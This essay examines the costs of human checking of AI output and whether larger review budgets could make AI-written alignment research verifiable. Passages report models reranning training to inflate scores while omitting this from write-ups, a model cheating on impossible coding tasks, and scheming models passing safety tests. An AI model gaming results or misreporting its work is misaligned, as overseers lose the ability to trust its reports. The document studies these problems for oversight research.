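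A longer review would probably have prevented many of these errors in mathematics. Of the mathematics answers in the group that failed the first check, 36.8% were wrong and fewer than 4% were uncertain, so experts who took the time could usually determine whether an answer was correct. In physics and engineering, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in that group remained uncertain after the recheck. This may reflect a real limit on what experts can establish, but Zhai and colleagues also chose to be cautious in fields where correctness is harder to verify.

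The organisers' selection method made careful checking unusually valuable. Writers had to submit questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions people write have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 questions, 95 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones would then be accepted, so 34% of the accepted questions would be faulty. A reviewer who expected the original 5% would greatly underestimate the value of an hour of checking.

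At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, an hour of expert checking for each of the 2,500 questions would have cost $250,000, half as much as the prizes. The organisers later paid for more checking through audits and rewards for reporting errors. Leaving errors for users to find can be economical, because users look hardest at the questions that matter to them. But until the errors were fixed, people were comparing models using scores that were partly wrong.

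### Why people skip checks they have time for

An organisation can pay for an hour of checking and not get it, because the evaluator decides how hard to work. She can apply the same rule as her employer, but she applies it to her own reward for a correct judgement. Wen and colleagues' readers earned $1.50 more for a right answer than for a wrong one. On the accuracy curve with k = 3 and a ceiling of 95%, the first minute of checking would be worth 1.50 × 0.45/3, or about 22 cents, to such a reader. A reader who valued their time at more than $13.50 an hour would do best to guess immediately.

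Yet those readers used their full three minutes. People also work carefully out of habit, interest or fear of losing the job. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, bonuses did little to improve accuracy. So the cost-benefit account probably explains some skipped checks, such as following an AI's advice without reading a long explanation, but it doesn't predict how hard a particular person will work.

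Evaluators are more tempted to skip checks when errors are rare. An evaluator who has found nothing wrong in her last fifty checks has some reason to think the next one will be a waste of time. Naito, citing research on automation, writes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that do occur. These extra misses change the earlier calculation, in which 1% of outputs stayed faulty whether the model made errors in 10% of them or 2%. If rarity also makes errors slower to find, so that k rises from 3 to 4, the faulty share rises to 1.3%. A more reliable model could then leave the employer with slightly less reliable results.

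Getting an evaluator to check carefully can also cost far more than her time. Suppose that a proper check always finds any error and takes effort she values at $5. Her employer can't see whether she has checked, only whether the output later fails, so it pays her a fee for each approved output that doesn't fail and the same fee for each justified rejection. If 10% of outputs are faulty, an evaluator who approves everything saves $5 of effort per output but loses her fee one time in ten. The fee must therefore be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile for her. If only 1% are faulty, it must be at least $500.

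If each error loses the employer $300, checking an output that has a 10% chance of being faulty saves her $30 on average. That is six times the cost of the effort but less than the $50 fee, so she won't buy the check, even though she and the checker could both gain if she could observe the work.

One remedy is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known error into one output in ten and pays the evaluator $50 for each one she finds, checking earns her an average of $5 per output, which just covers her effort. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Otherwise the evaluator will learn to look for planted errors and ignore the rest.

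Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly, through comprehension audits. Independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and spend perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people have to explain, without AI help, how it works and why they built it that way. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

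Such audits could be fairly cheap because they cover only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 projects to be equally sure of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to also make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. But no AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, so their cost and effect are unknown.

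### When other people bear the harm

An employer may also spend too little on checking because she doesn't pay for all the damage that errors cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes this central to its model of how AI will change the economy. The model sorts work into four kinds by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long the consequences take to appear.

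| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues argue that more and more work will move into the Runaway Risk Zone. A firm that uses unverified AI output in that zone keeps the profits, while part of the harm falls on others or stays hidden for years. Each firm can therefore rationally skip verification even when everyone would be better off if all firms paid for it.

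Under the spending rule, the gap between private and public interest does the most harm where checking is slow. Suppose a correct judgement on the slower-to-check output is worth $20 to the firm and $40 to other people. The best budget for everyone combined is 9.9 minutes, which gives 80% accuracy. The firm counts only its own $20 and buys no checking, which leaves it $3.90 better off per output than the 9.9-minute check would, and everyone else $12 worse off. With the older, quicker-to-check output, the firm would still buy 3.3 minutes, half of what would be best for everyone.

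Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms liable for the harm. If courts made the firm pay the full $40 every time, it would choose the 9.9 minutes. But someone has to discover the error and trace it to the firm. If that happens half the time, a correct judgement is worth $40 to the firm, which then pays for 6.2 minutes of checking and gets 72.5% accuracy.

The argument depends on verification remaining expensive. Proof checkers already lower the cost of some of it, and the software company extended automated review to most of its code within months. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems can miss the same errors. For example, the Remote Labor Index's automated judge rated newer models too highly, though mainly because the judge lacked software skills.

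They also expect a shortage of people who can verify. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the work themselves, so if AI takes over entry-level tasks, fewer of them will become experts. Gan looked for early signs of this in US employment data and found no significant effect on entry-age workers. Employment has grown more slowly in occupations that mostly produce work than in those that mostly judge it, but that was already true in 2012 and did not change noticeably after 2022. Gan did not examine hiring, and a shortage of senior evaluators would take years to appear, so the prediction remains open.

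The evidence so far is consistent with the claim that firms underspend on checking because others bear the harm, but it doesn't establish it. Humanity's Last Exam saved reviewing time, and everyone who relied on its early scores bore some of the harm. But the errors also embarrassed its organisers, who may instead have underestimated how many there were.

The software company too let human review fall behind, even though it could lose customers over bugs in its product. Its target may have contributed, because it counted merged pull requests and gave nobody credit for careful reviewing. A developer who spends an hour reviewing a colleague's code has an hour less for her own. A firm can therefore check too little even when it bears all the consequences of its mistakes, and liability would help only if it led managers to change what they reward.

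A better test would compare similar work before and after a change in who pays for errors, such as a new liability law. If Catalini and colleagues are right, firms should spend more on checking once they become liable, and the increase should be largest for output that is slow to check.

### What AI companies spend

The leading AI companies publish little that would let an outsider estimate how much they spend on checking. OpenAI and Anthropic report how productive their staff are, how much of the research their models do and how often people have to step in. These figures don't measure how much checking takes place, because people may step in after reading the work closely or just because it crashed.

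Costs for single projects are easier to estimate. GDPval needs roughly 2,000 hours of expert grading for each model, which would cost about $200,000 at the same invented rate of $100 an hour. That is a small sum for a company that trains leading models, but it covers grading for only 220 tasks.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies are arranging more outside checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Neither has promised that these evaluators will test whether staff understand the work they approve, and the commitments don't show how much expert time the companies will pay for.

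People at the AI companies seem to be reading less of their code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep pace with its models. These are a few people's accounts rather than measurements. But the amount of code is growing so quickly that a company could spend more on expert review every year and still buy less of it per piece of work.

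## Whether more checking time would make alignment research verifiable

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is experimental, such as training a model to hide a goal and testing which auditing methods reveal it. Other work consists of arguments, for example about whether a safety method that works on today's models would still work on much more capable ones.

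AI systems do a growing share of research at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person still has to supervise and approve work that Claude leads, but doesn't have to understand it.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that alignment research will need help from AI, because if AI speeds up work on making models more capable while alignment still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time.

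In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how an automated alignment programme might run. AI agents and human researchers study the next model and combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. An unnoticed mistake could therefore lead the company to use a dangerous model in the next assessment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the agents never try to sabotage anything.

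### Alignment and capabilities research as things to check

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, is often easy to check. A team changes a training method, trains a model and looks at whether its benchmark score rose or its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell. Alignment researchers have no such measure of what they care about most, whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance. They can't safely give it the chance and watch, so they run honesty tests or study weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they are concerned about.

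Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it.

| How people check the work | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| See whether a number improved | Lower loss on predicting text | A lower rate of cheating on tests |
| Use experiments or formal reasoning | Explaining why a training method works | Tracing which parts of a model produce a false answer |
| Think and argue about it | An overall plan for building more capable AI | A case that a safety method will work on future models |

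He calls work in the last row conceptual research. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future also belong there, and people have a poor record of settling disagreements in either. The category depends on how people can test an idea, not on how they came up with it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

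A lot of alignment research is easier to check than this suggests. Carlsmith thinks the experimental part compares well with biology or physics, because researchers can rerun a model quickly and look inside it. The experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

Some alignment work even has a score. In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, which imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The usual measure is

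performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but deciding whether the result would hold for people supervising a far more capable model still takes judgement.

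Capabilities research can also be harder to check than it appears from its scores. Owen and Bye report an experiment at Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the gains with those from a published method the models had never seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gains. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules.

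Both Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better-looking score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Records of the models' work showed that both knew this would inflate the results, and an evaluator would have needed those records to find out.

Capabilities researchers tend to discover mistakes of this kind eventually, because a useless technique won't make a better product. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that revenue gives capabilities work an objective test that alignment lacks. A company can also repeat a failed training run, but may not be able to recover from deploying a misaligned model.

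### An argument for larger budgets

The evidence on short time limits suggests an optimistic argument about alignment research:

1. Researchers measured the reported falls in accuracy under small checking budgets.
2. Larger budgets would restore accuracy.
3. AI companies could afford those budgets.
4. They would pay them for work as important as this.

If all of this is true, people will be able to verify AI-written alignment research. A fall in accuracy would then be a sign that too little had been spent on checking, and a company could hand more of the research to AI as long as it also paid for more checking.

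The claim about small time budgets is the best supported. Most of the experiments allowed between 45 seconds and about an hour, and ordinary reviews of safety research can be just as short. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging entries to a three-day AI safety event. The organisers expected him to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback, which he thought was about right. His bigger problem was that his standard dropped by three quarters of a level over eight reports, which reading each one more carefully would not have fixed. He noticed the drop only because he had written a script to check for it.

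One objection is that people sometimes misjudge research for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Alignment researchers also still disagree about which existing work in their field is good, as Carlsmith notes, and they have had years to read it.

But neither example measures how accuracy changes with the time spent on a judgement. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905, so they had lacked evidence and a better theory, not time to read. The examples therefore don't refute the claim about small budgets, but that claim gives the optimist little support, because results under a short time limit don't show how people would perform with a longer one.

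### Whether checking is easier than doing

Optimists who think more checking time would restore accuracy often argue that evaluation is easier than generation. In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, used this argument in his case for automating alignment research. His examples included academic papers, which take far longer to write than to review, even though reviewers often disagree. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued the same year that checking research is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. If they are right, people could supervise AI systems that do better research than people can.

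John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied in a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He traces the intuition that verification is easier than generation to computer science, where many well-known problems, such as guessing a password, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. These problems belong to a class called NP, which computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so the intuition comes from examples chosen for being checkable.

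Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running, where a solution is easier to produce than to check in general. Anyone can write such a program in a single line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

This refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but Leike and Christiano need only the weaker claim that it is usually easier in research. An employer can also choose to accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt. Similarly, a company could refuse any alignment method whose safety its researchers can't check. The risk is that it might then have to reject every method good enough to use on a very capable model.

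Carlsmith takes a position in between. He argues that if people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise a good solution when a colleague produces one. But they know more about the colleague than about an AI system, and can usually assume that she was trying to find the right answer and not just to please the reviewer. Without that assurance, they would need to review the same paper more thoroughly.

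He suggests recovering some of the assurance by studying how models behave on work that people can check. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They could train a model on the first level and see whether it stays reliable on the second. If it does, that is some evidence that it would also be reliable on the third.

Carlsmith lists more human labour, better evaluators and more time among the ways to improve a review, but he doubts that they always work. He doesn't think a huge team of crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the work into small tasks and AI systems debated the difficult points in front of them. Specialists might also be unable to evaluate AI-produced research that went well beyond their own. He is more hopeful about research at the level of today's best human experts,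 which he wants to automate first.

### Errors that careful checking could miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written alignment research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong. This is the best objection to the claim that more checking time restores accuracy.

Bowkis and colleagues build on Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, and fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, as almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these.

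They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch than those in human research, partly because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers overlook. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who knew to check file names could find this in seconds, but others might never look. Some arguments may also rely on concepts that no person can follow.

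Even if every paper is sound, the overall assessment can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming but share an assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper's test always clears a model that isn't scheming, and clears a scheming one half the time. If the tests are independent, ten good results reduce the risk to

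0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ÷ (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%,

or about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose the tests work this way only if a shared theory of AI behaviour is right, and clear every model if it is wrong. If the theory has a 90% chance of being right, a scheming model passes all ten tests with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. The risk after ten good results is then about 2.5%, or 1 in 41, a hundred times higher than in the previous case. Ten more papers of the same kind would barely change it, and neither would another month spent checking each paper's data and calculations, since there is nothing wrong with them.

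If evaluators spent the time on new experiments that raised confidence in the shared theory from 90% to 99%, the risk would fall sharply, to about 0.3%. So in this example, a larger budget helps only if the evaluators know which assumption to test and can test it.

However, Bowkis and colleagues define hard tasks as those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, without saying how much time, money or help the people have. Some of these tasks might stop being hard with a large enough checking budget. They mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve, but they also say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They argue from incentives and training that future errors won't be, but they have no measurements to show it.

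Proposed experiments would provide some evidence. Researchers could give non-specialists work that specialists can already judge, or have AI agents repeat finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests similar tests for conceptual research, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. If researchers also varied the time allowed, they could plot how accuracy changes with checking time for something close to alignment research.

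### When people check AI-written research

The most direct evidence so far comes from Epoch AI, where staff graded models on the organisation's own work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. For instance, they could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

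A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two had nearly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading therefore revealed a large difference that less laborious tests had missed. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges.

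These results give the optimist some support. Experts who checked carefully found serious faults in AI-written research, including the padded results in the training experiment. But Epoch's staff knew the work well because it was their own, and in the training experiment they had a published method to compare with. Someone assessing the safety of a new model would have neither advantage. The results also leave out any errors the graders missed.

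It would help to know how long experts take to find the flaws in an AI-written paper, but published timings are hard to find. Hong and colleagues rightly say that their grading takes more work than most benchmarks require, but that doesn't help much in setting a budget.

### Whether companies could afford it

If two specialists each spend 40 hours checking an AI-written alignment paper, at the made-up rate of $100 an hour used earlier, the check costs $8,000. Checking a thousand papers would cost $8 million, which a leading AI company could easily pay. Those thousand papers would also take 80,000 hours of work, or a year's work for about 50 people at 1,600 hours each.

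If AI agents wrote 100,000 papers a year, the same review would take 5,000 specialists. Carlsmith observes that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback. A company might therefore be unable to hire that many at any realistic salary until more people had trained.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem for science in general. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep out many bad ones. AI has removed most of that work without making papers much easier to check. Reviewers can often guess from an abstract whether a result is new or important, but to find out whether it is true, they have to trace the argument through the methods and evidence, and everyone else who wants to be sure has to do the same.

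More reliable AI would reduce the number of checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a series of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, a person has to step in every 22 steps to keep at least an 80% chance of no errors between checks. That comes to about 45 checks in a project of 1,000 steps. At 99.9% reliability, a person has to step in every 223 steps, so about 45 checks are enough for a project of 10,000 steps.

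So if reliability and volume increase together, the number of checks need not grow. But a person who has to read everything since the last check now has ten times as much to read. Liang assumes that at least some fixed share of the output needs reading, so human effort grows in proportion to output even if better AI lowers the effort per step. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The main exception is work that a machine can check.

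Companies could also make the research easier to check. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the text. The author makes the map once, and every reviewer can then examine one link at a time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that contain most of the information. Either approach could save a lot of specialist time, though a reviewer would still have to check that nothing important was missing.

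### Whether companies would pay

The importance of alignment research should make long checking times easier to justify. Under the spending rule from the previous section, making a correct judgement a thousand times more valuable adds only about 7k to the best checking time, since ln 1,000 is 6.9. If k is one week, that is about seven extra weeks of work, which is very little compared with the harm a misaligned model could do.

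Carlsmith adds a commercial reason for optimism. Companies also want to automate biology, business strategy and capabilities research, which all require people to judge work that has no simple score. The methods companies develop for this might carry over to alignment, but he worries that they could arrive too late, after AI has sped up the development of much more capable systems.

The main objection is that checking slows a company down while its competitors keep going. If human review becomes the bottleneck that Anthropic expects, a company can deal with it by reviewing less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic is on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and is moving towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic systems review the work and people intervene only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who writes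 as "roon" said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

These remarks are about software and research in general, and a company might well be stricter with a safety assessment. Still, they suggest that people stop reading because there is too much to read. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. If so, more checking time would make alignment research verifiable for now, but companies might still not provide it. Carlsmith considers underinvestment one of the most serious ways that automated alignment research could go wrong, and the only remedy he offers is to do the work.

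### Reviews that arrive too late

Even a company willing to pay any price has to finish checking before it makes its decision. Hiring more reviewers adds hours of work each week, but some steps have to be done in order. For example, a reviewer has to understand the central argument before she can decide which experiments to repeat, and she has to see the results before she can judge the research as a whole.

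Suppose a review takes 1,000 hours of work, and 300 of those hours have to be done in sequence. If N reviewers split the other 700 hours equally, the review takes 300 + 700/N hours. At 40 hours a week each, one reviewer needs 25 weeks, ten need a little over nine, and a team of any size needs at least seven and a half. If a company has to decide within six weeks whether to deploy a model, it can't get a complete review in time by hiring more reviewers.

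Larger projects can therefore take longer to check even when a company hires in proportion. In Liang's model, even with the best possible use of teams, calendar time grows with the square root of the task's size, so four times as much work takes twice as long. Ma also argues that checking a complex claim is harder to divide among many workers than producing plausible claims. AI agents could write a hundred papers in parallel overnight, but the reviewers would still have to work out how the papers fit together.

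Delay also builds up when research arrives faster than people can check it. If agents produce 100 papers a week and reviewers check 80, 1,040 papers will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait 13 weeks before anyone opens it. Even if the reviewers are perfectly accurate, the company could be training another model by then.

Carlsmith suggests that people could check automated research while it continues and step in only if they find a problem. This works well when mistakes are easy to undo. If a reviewer finds a faulty experiment three weeks late, the company loses three weeks of work that relied on it. But if the company has already deployed a model because of that experiment, the model may have done harm by then. It may also have helped write the next safety assessment, so reviewers would have to recheck that assessment too.

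Companies could start reviews earlier, or settle the most important assumptions before agents write hundreds of papers that rely on them. AI could also speed up the experiments needed to test a result. Otherwise, the only way to get more calendar time is to postpone the decision, which is one reason Carlsmith wants companies to be able to slow down capabilities work. In the example above, a company with six weeks would have to wait at least ten more days or deploy the model based on an unfinished review.
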